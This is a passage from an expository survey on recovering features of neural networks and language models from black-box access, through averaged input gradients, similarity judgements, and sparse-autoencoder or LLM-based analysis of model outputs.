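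Rounding limits how small the steps can be. If the black box rounds its outputs to two decimal places, steps of 0.01 still give slopes of 42 and 56. With steps of 0.0001, it returns 49.00 and 49.01, so the estimated gradient is (0, 100), which points in the wrong direction. Steps that are too large also cause errors, because the slope changes over the step.

With d inputs, each gradient takes d + 1 queries. A colour image of 96 by 96 pixels has 27,648 inputs, so averaging over 1,000 images would take about 28 million queries. There are several ways to reduce this:

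- Measure fewer slopes. Two queries give the slope along any direction, so an outsider can test a few directions at each point instead of every input. *Computing Active Subspaces Efficiently with Gradient Sketching* (2015) estimates active subspaces from a limited number of measurements.
- Use what is known about the function. A quadratic's slope is exactly half the difference between its values one unit ahead and one unit behind. Here f(2, 1) = 100 and f(0, 1) = 16, so the slope at (1, 1) is 42, with no need for tiny steps. *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) also obtains exact slopes from a few queries, for a special class of polynomial networks. The number of queries per slope does not grow with the number of inputs.
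- Fit another model to existing queries and use its gradients. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, study polynomials that depend on only a few input directions. They fit a kernel model, which makes predictions by comparing an input with known examples. They prove that its AGOP can recover the right subspace even while its predictions are still poor.

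### A subspace instead of units

The function f(x) = x₁² + x₂² has the gradient (2x₁, 2x₂). With the same normal inputs, its AGOP is 4 times the identity matrix, so the average squared slope is 4 in every direction. The AGOP therefore gives no reason to prefer the directions of x₁ and x₂ over those of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, or any other perpendicular pair. A network whose hidden units square their inputs could compute this function with either pair, because (x₁ + x₂)²/2 + (x₁ − x₂)²/2 also equals x₁² + x₂².

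Even when the eigenvalues differ, the eigenvectors may not match any unit. Tansley and colleagues consider a network that computes ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), with inputs equally likely to fall in each of the four quadrants. The AGOP has rows (½, ¼) and (¼, ½). Its leading eigenvector points along (1, 1), but one unit responds only to x₁ and the other only to x₂. The output bends along x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, and an outsider could find the units from those bends, but averaging the gradients discards where the bends are.

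The AGOP does constrain the first layer. If the first layer multiplies the input by W₁ and the rest of the network computes g, then ∇f(x) = W₁ᵀ∇g(W₁x). Every gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the first-layer units' weight vectors, and so is every AGOP eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue. For example, if a digit classifier's AGOP has 40 nonzero eigenvalues, its first layer must have at least 40 units. This holds regardless of how the network was trained.

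*TrIM* (2024) shows that if a function depends on only a few input directions, then under mild assumptions the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues span exactly the space of those directions.

### The neural feature ansatz

*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) proposed a much closer link between gradients and weights. Its neural feature ansatz (an educated guess) is that in a trained network, W₁ᵀW₁ is proportional to the AGOP. In later versions, it can be proportional to a power of the AGOP. Each diagonal entry of W₁ᵀW₁ is the sum of the squared weights from one input, and the other entries compare the weights from two different inputs.

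If the ansatz held exactly, an outsider with gradients could work out W₁ᵀW₁ up to an overall factor. They couldn't identify the units, because rotating W₁ leaves W₁ᵀW₁ the same. But they could calculate how far apart the first layer places any two inputs before the activation function, since the squared distance is (x − x′)ᵀW₁ᵀW₁(x − x′). They could then cluster inputs by these distances, which they could not learn from the outputs of networks A and C alone.

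Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the ansatz by measuring the Pearson correlation between the entries of the two matrices:

- For networks trained to recognise a necktie, a smile, rosy cheeks or stubble in photographs of faces, the correlation in the first layer was between 0.970 and 0.998.
- For ReLU networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained on 121 classification tasks with tabular data, the median correlation was above 0.85. The researchers had started the first layer's weights near zero and subtracted the starting weights before comparing the matrices.
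- In a smaller network trained to recognise rosy cheeks, the correlation was above 0.78 in the second to fifth layers.

Tansley and colleagues note that researchers have also observed the relation in convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers. But for every layer after the first, the relation involves the gradient with respect to that layer's input, so an outsider would need the internal activations or would have to recover the earlier layers first.

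In one experiment, a network trained to detect lipstick was about 91% accurate, but the researchers were surprised to find that the largest diagonal entries of its AGOP were for pixels around the eyes. When they replaced the lips in every test photograph with one person's lips, accuracy fell by only 3.66 percentage points. Replacing the eyes reduced it by 27.22 points, to slightly above chance. The researchers had used the AGOP to find a candidate feature that nobody had listed beforehand, and the replacements confirmed that the network relied on it.

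### A pattern in clock arithmetic

In *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024), Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues used the same matrix to find a more abstract feature. They studied arithmetic modulo 61, in which results wrap around after 60 as hours do on a clock. They encoded each of the two numbers to be combined as 61 inputs, one set to 1 and the rest to 0.

One experiment used kernel models that repeatedly compute their own average gradient outer product (AGOP) and use it to transform their inputs. For addition, the part of the AGOP matrix that compares the first number's inputs with the second's became constant along its diagonals, which wrap around the edges. The first-layer weights of trained neural networks had the same kind of pattern and correlated highly with the networks' AGOPs. Nearly all the inputs matter equally in this task, so a list of the most important ones would have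 missed the pattern.

For multiplication, the pattern appeared only after the researchers reordered the numbers as successive powers of 2 (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 3, and so on), which turns multiplication into addition of exponents. Calculating the matrix was routine, but interpreting it required some number theory.

The kernel models do not learn exactly as neural networks do. In *K-Inverse-RFM*, Pasternak (2025) found that they performed worse than networks on modular arithmetic when the training labels contained errors or some numbers appeared more often than others. Changing how the kernel models used their training labels closed some or all of the gap.

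### What is proved about the ansatz

The ansatz cannot hold for every network. The scaling symmetry of ReLU units changes W₁ᵀW₁ but not the outputs, so the AGOP doesn't change either. Any proof of the ansatz must therefore assume something about how the network got its weights.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved the ansatz in several restricted settings. In one, a network learns from a single example, and only its first layer changes, starting from zero. In another, the later layers are random and infinitely wide, and the proof averages over their weights. Tansley and colleagues proved it for linear networks of any depth. With L layers, W₁ᵀW₁ equals the AGOP raised to the power 1/L if the layers start balanced and training follows an idealised, continuous form of gradient descent. If the layers start unbalanced, weight decay makes the two matrices converge to each other over time. None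 of these proofs covers an ordinary nonlinear network whose layers all train together.

Tansley and colleagues also found that the ansatz fails for ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂). With one unit for each input and weights of 1, W₁ᵀW₁ is the identity matrix, which is not proportional to any positive power of the AGOP. Adding a unit with incoming weights (1, 1) and an outgoing weight of zero changes W₁ᵀW₁ to the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), which is proportional to the AGOP. The two networks give the same output for every input, so someone who sees only inputs and outputs cannot check whether the ansatz holds.

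This example also shows that high correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The Pearson correlation between the identity matrix and the AGOP is 1, even though the matrices aren't proportional, because Pearson correlation ignores a constant added to every entry. The effect is probably much smaller in large matrices with many entries near zero.

Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, show how many different hidden layers can lie behind one AGOP. They study ReLU networks that compute a linear function, such as 2x₁. A network can compute it with two units:

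2 ReLU(x₁) − 2 ReLU(−x₁)

Or it can use four units, none of which points along x₁:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Both networks have the gradient (2, 0) everywhere, so their AGOPs are identical. Tsikouras and colleagues proved that with four or more units there are infinitely many such alternatives, but that training usually doesn't produce them. If the weights start small enough, standard training on normally distributed inputs very probably brings every unit's direction close to the line of the function's gradient. An outsider who knew that a network had been trained this way could therefore infer the direction of its units, but not how much each unit contributes, because that depends on the starting weights.

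### A relation that holds when training ends

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replaced the ansatz with a relation they could prove. When training with weight decay settles, the gradient of the total loss with respect to W₁ is zero. Multiplying that equation by W₁ᵀ and rearranging it gives

W₁ᵀW₁ = −(1/nλ) Σ (∇ℓᵢ)xᵢᵀ,

where n is the number of training examples, λ is the strength of the weight decay, and ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i with respect to the input. In tests on image classifiers with five hidden layers, this formula generally matched the weights better than the AGOP did by the end of training. It matched poorly for most of the time before that.

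For the first layer, the formula requires no internal activations, but it does require the training examples and their labels. The developer of a commercial model has these and an outsider usually doesn't.

In *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, Akash Kumar (2026) found another difference between gradients and weights. Kumar trained ReLU networks to imitate a "teacher" network in 33 configurations. In all of them, the leading directions of the trained network's AGOP matched the teacher's, or were still moving towards them, while the training loss oscillated. But the first layer's weights did not always concentrate along the teacher's directions. Kumar notes that this does not by itself refute the ansatz, which concerns the network's own AGOP. Still, someone with only black-box access can find the teacher's directions without learning where most of the weights point.

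### What the average hides

Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed a dataset on which the ansatz fails badly. The correct output is 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and all but about one in 100,000 inputs are (1, 1, 0, 0). The slopes along x₃ and x₄ are zero at that input, so the AGOP mostly reflects x₁ and x₂. But the network's weights mostly reflect x₃ and x₄, because their product has a coefficient 50 times as large. The AGOP's similarity to W₁ᵀW₁ was below 0.068, where 1 means exactly proportional. The similarity for the theorem's formula was 0.994.

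An outsider doesn't have to copy the training data, and averaging over more varied inputs would reveal x₃ and x₄. But if a model reacts to a rare pattern and the sample contains nothing like it, the gradients may not show that the pattern matters.

The AGOP can also overstate a direction's importance. In another example from Tansley and colleagues, the output is x₂ plus a small, fast ripple in x₁. If the ripple is cos(100x₁)/10, the output always stays within 0.1 of x₂. Yet the average squared slope is about 50 along x₁ and only 1 along x₂, so the AGOP ranks x₁ first. Estimating the slopes with steps of 0.5 would put x₂ first, because changing x₁ by any amount changes the output by at most 0.2. The most important direction therefore depends on the size of the input changes that an outsider cares about.

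### From pixels to text

Typed text can change only in discrete steps, but a gradient describes what would happen between them. Modular arithmetic, whose valid inputs are also discrete, shows why this matters. Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained two kernel models to add modulo 61, one using the AGOP and the other using their own formula. Both answered every test pair correctly, but their matrices were different, so someone who saw only the models' answers to valid pairs of numbers could not have told which matrix belonged to which model.

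Researchers have tried to approximate gradients for language models by changing words in the prompt. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) swaps a token for one of its nearest neighbours in embedding space, samples several responses to each version of the prompt, and tests whether their meaning has changed. This gives a score for each token in one prompt, but it doesn't find a direction shared by many prompts.

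Shao, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closer to estimating a full gradient in *Reading Between the Lines*. Their method, ZeroPrint, replaces words in a set of prompts with words of similar meaning and records the model's text responses. It represents the prompts and responses as vectors, then uses regression to estimate how changes in the prompt vectors change the response vectors. This gives an approximate Jacobian, a table containing one gradient for each number in the response vector.

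ZeroPrint was better than earlier black-box methods at recognising whether one model derives from another. That suggests the estimated gradients contain something characteristic of each model, but Shao and colleagues use them to fingerprint models, not to discover features. An AGOP computed from these Jacobians would give directions in the space of the vectors chosen to represent the text. Since ZeroPrint has access only to text, those vectors cannot be the black box's own activations. Word substitutions also cover only a few of the ways a prompt can change, so the estimate would miss any direction that none of them varies.

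## What do a model's similarity judgements reveal?

An outsider who sees only a language model's text answers can still ask it which of several things are most alike, even though typed text rules out the tiny input changes needed to estimate gradients. Psychologists have long studied people this way because they could not observe mental representations directly. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compares researchers studying a closed AI model to psychologists before modern neuroscience, and recommends similarity judgements among other methods from psychology.

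Researchers use a model's similarity judgements to try to find the dimensions, such as size or edibility, along which it compares things. These dimensions are features in the sense that they are properties of the inputs. They might also correspond to directions in the model's activations, but researchers can check this only if they have access to those activations.

### From distances to a map

Suppose someone rates how different four round objects are:

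| | Cherry | Melon | Marble | Football |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry | 0 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Melon | 4 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Marble | 3 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Football | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

Multidimensional scaling looks for points whose distances match a table like this. Here a flat map is enough, with the cherry at (0, 0), the melon at (4, 0), the marble at (0, 3) and the football at (4, 3). Small objects are on the left and large ones on the right, with fruit at the bottom and manufactured things at the top, even though nobody mentioned size or kind.

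The classical version of the method squares the distances, converts them into dot products between points measured from their common centre, and calculates the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. Here they are 16, 9, 0 and 0. Only two are nonzero, so the objects vary in two dimensions. In 1962 the psychologist Roger Shepard showed that, with enough items, the order of the distances nearly determines the map. This is useful because someone who rates one pair 4 and another 2 may not mean that the first pair is exactly twice as different.

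Human similarity judgements can depend on the direction of the comparison, unlike the distance between two points. In 1977 Amos Tversky reported that people considered North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea.

### The odd one out

People also differ in how they use rating scales, so many researchers instead show three items, such as the suit, flamingo and car in *VICE* (2022), and ask which is the odd one out. Someone who picks the flamingo has judged the suit and the car to be the most similar pair.

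The third item provides a context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which go together as food when the third item is a table, but perhaps not when it is wine.

To find the dimensions behind many such choices, researchers give each object i a list of weights xᵢ, with one weight per dimension and none below zero. The probability that someone judges objects i and j to be the most similar pair, when the third object is k, is

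exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)].

Suppose there are two dimensions, food and drink, and the weights are (2, 0) for the tomato, (1, 2) for milk, (1, 2) for wine and (0, 0) for the table. The dot product of tomato and milk is 2, and the table's dot product with either is 0, so the table is the odd one out with a probability of 79%. If wine replaces the table, milk and wine have the largest dot product, 5, and the tomato becomes the odd one out with a probability of 91%.

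In practice, only the choices are known, so the weights have to be estimated from them. A computer starts with random weights and adjusts them to make the recorded choices more probable, while a penalty on the total weight pushes as many weights as possible towards zero. It then drops any dimension on which every object has a weight close to zero. In 2020, Martin Hebart and colleagues used this method to find 49 dimensions in people's judgements of 1,854 everyday objects. They found 66 in a later analysis of 4.7 million choices.

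*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists the 66 dimensions, which include "food-related", "red" and "wood-related or brown". As the last label shows, a dimension can be hard to interpret. If most of the wooden objects in a collection are brown, people's choices may not reveal whether they were using the material or the colour.

An outsider needs to ask about only a fraction of the possible triplets. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*, used a theoretical estimate that n items in d dimensions require about n × d × log₂ n judgements. For 128 objects in 30 dimensions, that is about 27,000 judgements, compared with 341,376 possible triplets.

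### Which axes?

Suppose the weights are (2, 0) for an apple and bread, and (0, 2) for a car and a bus. The axes then stand for food and vehicles. Rotating the map by 45 degrees changes the weights to about (1.41, 1.41) for the foods and (−1.41, 1.41) for the vehicles. The first axis now contrasts food with vehicles, and all four objects have the same weight on the second. The rotation doesn't change the dot products, so both sets of axes predict the same choices.

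Factor analysis, which psychologists developed to explain correlations between test scores by a few hidden factors, has the same ambiguity. The weights that connect each test to each factor are called loadings, and they form a table Λ. If the factors are uncorrelated, the correlations between different tests are the entries of ΛΛᵀ. For any rotation R, replacing Λ with ΛR gives ΛRRᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ, because RRᵀ is the identity matrix. Every rotation therefore gives the same correlations, and collecting more scores would not show which one is right.

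The method for odd-one-out choices selects the original axes by assumption. It forbids negative weights, and the rotated axes give vehicles some negative weights. Its penalty also favours the original axes, because their weights add up to 8, compared with about 11.3 for the rotated axes if we ignore the minus signs. Sparse, non-negative axes tend to be easier to name than those from PCA, which can give every object a positive or negative value on every axis. But a model that represented the contrast between food and vehicles along a single direction could give the same answers, and the analysis would still report separate dimensions for food and vehicles.

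Factor analysis also has versions of feature discovery and feature testing. In exploratory factor analysis, every test can load on every factor, and the analyst chooses a rotation afterwards, often one that brings many loadings close to zero. In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst decides beforehand which loadings must be zero. Enough well-placed zeros rule out rotation, and the data can contradict the hypothesis. For example, if the hypothesis is that tests 1 and 2 depend only on one factor, and tests 3 and 4 only on a second, uncorrelated factor, then tests 1 and 3 should be uncorrelated, and a clear correlation between them would count against it. A good fit would support the hypothesis, but other hypotheses might imply the same correlations.

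In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues applied factor analysis to the benchmark scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. These factors describe how the models differ from one another. An ability that all 29 models had to the same degree would not produce a factor, however important it was to each of them. Such an analysis therefore does not reveal the features of any one model.

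### Sixty-six dimensions from ChatGPT and Gemini

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked two closed models the same 4.7 million odd-one-out questions that people had answered. ChatGPT-3.5 received the objects' names and written descriptions, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs. The questions covered about 0.44% of the 1.06 billion possible triplets of objects.

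The researchers kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the number found for people, although about 60 were enough for the predictions to stop improving. They then predicted choices that they had not used to fit the weights. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Because the models and people did not always answer the same question in the same way, Du and colleagues also estimated the best accuracy that any prediction could reach:

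| | Accuracy | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 63.4% | 73.8% |
| People | 64.1% | 67.2% |

To name a dimension, ten of the researchers looked at the 12 objects with the highest weights on it and wrote labels of one or two words. The lead researchers then chose a name. They judged 60 of ChatGPT's dimensions and 57 of Gemini's easy to interpret, compared with 62 of the human ones. Dimensions derived from random representations had no clear interpretation, so the method does not produce meaningful dimensions regardless of the data.

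About half of ChatGPT's dimensions (31) and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with at least one human dimension. Both models had dimensions for animals, food and technology. They also made some finer distinctions than people did, with dimensions for vegetables and livestock, but had none for red or black.

ChatGPT's lack of colour dimensions may be due more to the questions than to the model, because it was given general descriptions of the objects instead of their pictures. Du and colleagues found that a language model's choices came closer to people's when it was given descriptions of the particular images, which can mention colour and texture. Gemini was given the pictures, so its lack of colour dimensions is better evidence that colour had little influence on its choices.

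When the researchers repeated the fitting from 20 random starting points, most dimensions reappeared. For 37 of ChatGPT's dimensions, the average correlation with the closest match in each repeat was above 0.9. The dimensions are therefore fairly stable under the method's assumptions, but every repeat made the same assumptions, so this stability does not show that ChatGPT uses those dimensions internally.

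### Do the answers match the activations?

In principle, a model's similarity judgements need not match the distances between its hidden values. Similarity judgements are outputs, and networks A and C had identical outputs but different distances between their hidden values. Experiments are needed to find out how closely the two match in trained models.

Du and colleagues tried this with two open models and 48 objects. For Llama 3.1, the similarities derived from its answers correlated at 0.55 with those between its activations, so they shared about 30% of their variance. For Qwen2-VL, which also accepts images, the correlation was 0.38. However, Qwen's activations came only from the part that processes images, and later parts of the model also help produce the answer.

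The answers also resembled human judgements more than the activations did. For Qwen, the correlation with human similarities was 0.70 for answers and 0.42 for activations. For Llama, the correlations were close, at 0.51 for answers and 0.49 for activations. Someone who saw only Qwen's answers might therefore overestimate how human-like its internal representation of the images was.

Some studies of models' similarity choices cannot show whether features can be recovered from inputs and outputs, because they compute the choices from activations. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, for example, simulated 20 million choices among sets of three objects. For each set, it calculated the dot product of the network's activations for every pair and treated the pair with the largest product as the network's choice. Dimensions fitted to these choices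 summarise the activations, but someone who saw only the network's inputs and outputs could not have obtained the choices.

The largest direct comparison is by Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*. They gave eight open language models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, two tasks involving 5,000 common English nouns:

- In the forced-choice task, the model saw a word and 16 candidates, and picked the two most closely related to it. Over 313 questions, each word met all the others once.
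- In the free-association task, the model saw a word and wrote five others that came to mind. It did this 126 times for each word.

The researchers treated two words as similar if the model responded similarly to them, and compared these similarities with those between the words' activations in each layer. Averaged over models, layers and ways of extracting the activations, the correlation was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. Similarities from FastText, an older and much simpler set of word vectors, had a correlation of 0.20 with the activation similarities, so free association did no better than a baseline that doesn't use the model.

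Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the gap to the kind of data each task produces. If a model associates "dog" with "leash" and "cat" with "whiskers", those responses do not overlap, even though the model may represent the two animals similarly. In forced choice, the model judges every word against the same set of candidates, so the responses are easier to compare.

The forced-choice answers were less accurate about which words are closest to each other. On average, only one of a word's five nearest neighbours according to these answers was also among its five nearest in the activations, so clusters based on the answers would often group words differently from clusters based on the activations.

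The activations of the other seven models predicted the similarities inside the model under study much better than its own answers did. Their average similarities had a correlation of 0.74 with that model's. This supports the outsider's strategy of studying open models and assuming that a closed one is similar. But the model's answers did add some information specific to it. For words not used in fitting, the other models and two older sets of word vectors explained about 57% of the variance in similarities on average, and adding the model's forced-choice answers raised this by about two percentage points.

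A model also has no single internal similarity for its answers to match. Forced-choice answers agreed best with layers about 30% of the way through the network when the prompt focused on the word itself, and with layers about 72% of the way through when the researchers averaged a word's activations over 50 ordinary sentences. An outsider would not know which layer the answers resemble most. Even a researcher with access to the activations has to choose a measure of similarity, and *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns that nothing guarantees in advance that the measure reflects psychologically meaningful structure.

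*Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) compared answers and activations less directly, using 32 open models and 2,539 questions that asked which of two words is closer in meaning to a third. For each question, it recorded the answer most people gave, the word whose activations were more similar to the third word's and, for models trained to follow instructions, the model's own answer. Most people chose "meow" over "rat" as closer to "cat", but in every model without instruction training, the activations for "rat" were more similar to those for "cat".

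In small models, the activations matched people's judgements far more often than the answers did. For a Qwen 2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, activations from the best layer matched the human majority on 80% of questions, but the answers matched on only 44%, worse than guessing. In the 7-billion-parameter version, both figures were 79%. The small model's activations contained information about similarity that its answers did not reveal.

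Equal scores do not show that a model's answers match its activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the answers and the activations each agreed with the majority of people on 82% of questions. They could still have disagreed with each other on up to 36%, because the 18% on which each differed from the majority could be different questions. Linhardt and colleagues report the score of whichever layer agreed best with people, which gives the activations an advantage.

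### Different questions, different maps

If similarity judgements reveal a stable representation, different ways of asking should produce similar maps. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested this with 15 tools and 15 animals (reptiles and amphibians). They used three tasks: listing and checking each item's properties, choosing which of two items is more similar to a third, and rating the similarity of pairs from 1 to 7.

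People's maps from any two tasks shared 72% to 96% of their variance, even though the property lists came from Dutch speakers in Belgium and the other judgements from Americans. GPT-3's map from the ratings shared less than half its variance with either of its other two maps. Suresh and colleagues suggest that the model may have no stable core of concepts behind its answers.

Another explanation is that the models were bad at rating pairs. GPT-3's other two maps shared 72% of their variance, as much as the least similar pair of human maps. Ratings from FLAN-T5 XXL, an open model, did not reliably separate the animals from the tools. The small models that Linhardt and colleagues tested also answered poorly, although their activations agreed well with human judgements.

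Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, found a more stable structure inside a newer model, LLaMA3-70B. They gave it examples of descriptions paired with words, then a new description to name, and recorded its activations. The similarities between concepts after 24 or more examples correlated at about 0.97 with those after 120 examples, compared with 0.80 after a single example. But they varied only the examples, not the task, and measured activations instead of similarity judgements. Nobody appears to have repeated the three-task comparison on newer models, so it is unclear how far they share GPT-3's inconsistency. The large gap between forced choice and free association does show that the choice of task still matters.

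A model's similarity judgements should sometimes change with the question. A cherry is more like a melon in kind but more like a marble in size. In *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025), Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues asked three open models about 46 round objects, 25 of them manufactured and 21 of them fruits or vegetables, with sizes balanced across the two groups. When the question did not say how to compare the objects, the models mostly judged by kind. Someone who asked only that question might conclude that the models had no dimension for size, but they did judge by size to some extent when asked to.

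By choosing the items, the experimenter influences which dimensions an analysis can discover, even without naming any of them. Similarity judgements on triplets of everyday objects may show that a model distinguishes livestock from wild animals, but not whether it distinguishes sincere praise from sarcasm, because none of the items is a sentence.

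## Can a second model find the features in the outputs?

Similarity judgements cover only the items an experimenter shows the model. An outsider can instead send a black box a thousand ordinary prompts and look for patterns in its answers. Reading that many answers closely takes a long time, so researchers use a second model to do it. Nobody names the patterns beforehand, but the second model supplies the words used to describe them.

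The features found this way are properties of inputs and outputs. One might be that the black box often ends its answers with a question, and another that it adds jokes when the prompt is informal. Methods differ in detail, but most follow roughly these steps:

1. Collect the black box's outputs, or its scores for existing texts, and usually something to compare them with, such as another model's outputs.
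2. Use a second model to compute an embedding of each text, or of each word in its context.
3. Cluster the embeddings, or train a sparse autoencoder on them.
4. Have a language model read examples from each group and label the group in words.
5. Check on fresh texts whether the label predicts the black box's behaviour.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each embedding as a weighted sum of a few components out of thousands. For one answer, it might use 0.8 of a component for apologies and 0.5 of a component for bulleted lists, with every other weight at zero. Clustering would put the same answer in a single group. The components tend to be easy to name, like the dimensions fitted to odd-one-out choices. Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders on the activations of the model they are studying, but an outsider has to use a different model's embeddings.

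### Proposing differences and checking them

The simplest methods skip the embeddings and have a language model read the texts directly. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 five texts from each of two collections and had it complete a sentence about how they differ. They repeated this with other samples until they had 60 candidate descriptions, such as "is military-related". A second language model then judged each description on 400 random pairs of texts, and the system kept the five descriptions that best separated the collections.

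The verifier matters because a difference between two groups of five texts often arises by chance. Zhong and colleagues tested the system on 54 pairs of collections that people had already described. Without a verifier, a medium-sized GPT-3 came close to the human description for 4 pairs. Adding the verifier raised this to 17, training GPT-3 for the task raised it to 33, and using the largest GPT-3 raised it to 41, or 76%.

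*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar design to compare language models. GPT-4o reads two models' answers to the same prompts and proposes traits on which they differ, such as formality or friendliness. Two other language models judge which answer has more of each trait, and the system drops traits on which the judges rarely agree or the compared models hardly differ. A simple classifier then uses the remaining traits to guess which model wrote which answer. GPT-4o is given the pairs the classifier got wrong and proposes more traits.

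This last step checks for signs of features missing from the list. When Dunlap and colleagues compared Llama-3-70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the classifier was right 69% of the time after one round of discovering traits and 80% after three. It was right 72% of the time with a ready-made list of ten common traits, so the discovered traits did better only after GPT-4o had analysed the classifier's mistakes. Among other things, Llama used more humour and formatting and commented less on ethics. The discovered traits were no better than the ready-made ones at predicting which answer users preferred.

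### Selecting components before naming them

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents HypotheSAEs, a method that trains a sparse autoencoder on text embeddings and uses regression to select the components that best predict a target variable. A language model then reads examples and labels the selected components. This is cheap because the language model never has to judge thousands of candidates on every text. On a collection of congressional speeches, HypotheSAEs cost $1.29, compared with $69.92 for a method that tests many candidates with a language model.

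The target variables were clicks on headlines, restaurant ratings, and the political parties of members of Congress. If the target were a black-box classifier's score, the same steps would produce a list of input properties that predict the score.

A component may predict the target well while its label does not, because the label is only an approximate description. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on this loss. Let the separation of a property be the difference in the average target between texts with the property and texts without it, for a target between 0 and 1. The separation of the label differs from that of the component by at most

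(1 − m)/q.

Here m is the smaller of two shares: how often the component is active when the labelled property is present, and how often the property is present when the component is active. The number q is the smaller of the share of texts without the property and the share on which the component is inactive. If a component has a separation of 0.30, with m = 0.95 and q = 0.9, the label's separation is at least 0.24. If m is 0.7 instead, the possible loss is 0.33, which is more than the component's separation, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the label.

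Researchers can also check a label directly. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a common test in which a language model uses only the label to predict where in a text the component will be active. The researchers then measure how well these predictions correlate with the component's real activity.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied an existing autoencoder to text from other models. The autoencoder had learned 65,536 components from the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, so they ran every model's text through Llama. They counted how many of each model's answers activated each component, then used a language model to summarise the largest differences and check them. On 1,000 chat prompts, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models and invited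 further interaction 46 points more often.

### BehaviorBox

Methods that read only the answers learn nothing from the probabilities behind them. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, use those probabilities to find kinds of words that one language model predicts better than another:

1. They take about 80 million words of web pages, code, academic papers, books and encyclopedia articles, and record the probability that each of the two models gives to each word, based on the text before it.
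2. They use a third model, Longformer, to turn each word in its context into 768 numbers, and append the two probabilities. They scale up the probabilities to make up 70% of the vector's length, because two numbers among 770 would otherwise have little influence.
3. They train a sparse autoencoder with 3,000 components on these vectors, with about 50 components active per word.
4. For each component, they collect up to 50 words that activate it most. They keep the component if the median gap between the two models' probabilities is above 0.1, or if one model's probability is typically more than 2.7 times the other's.
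5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labels each group or rejects it as incoherent, then reviews its labels. The researchers correct or discard the labels that are still wrong.

The study compared versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 in six pairs: the 7-billion-parameter model against the 13-billion-parameter model in each family, a base model against its chat-trained version in each family, and one family against the other at each size. The larger models were better at unusual styles, such as archaic spelling and dialect.

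Some differences did not match the models' overall scores. Llama's chat version predicted the text much worse than the base model, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 13.9 per word against 9.9, but it did better on 17 of the 26 groups of words on which the two differed. The 17 included "were" in phrases like "if you were" and exclamation marks after emotional statements. Llama and OLMo models of the same size had almost equal perplexity, but comparing them produced the most groups.

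Many of the groups concern formatting, and some are duplicates. For example, the smaller OLMo model did better than the larger one on five groups, but four of those all describe references to original illustrations in HTML files. Retraining the autoencoder from different random weights produced partly different groups.

Tjuatja and Neubig chose and labelled the groups using the words they had trained the autoencoder on, so they needed a separate check. They took 500 freely written texts each from Llama-13B and OLMo-13B and tested whether eight strings from the groups were more frequent in the expected model's writing. Six were, including tabs for Llama and commas for OLMo. The support is moderate, because three of the six results would not remain significant after a standard correction for eight tests. A seventh string, "morrow", did not appear in the sample, but in 5,000 further texts from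 each model it appeared 20 times in Llama's and never in OLMo's.

BehaviorBox requires the probability that each model gives to every word in an existing text, so an outsider cannot use it on models that return only text. It also finds only differences between the two models. If both have learned to recognise sarcasm equally well, no group for sarcasm will pass the fourth step.

### Recovering differences that researchers already knew

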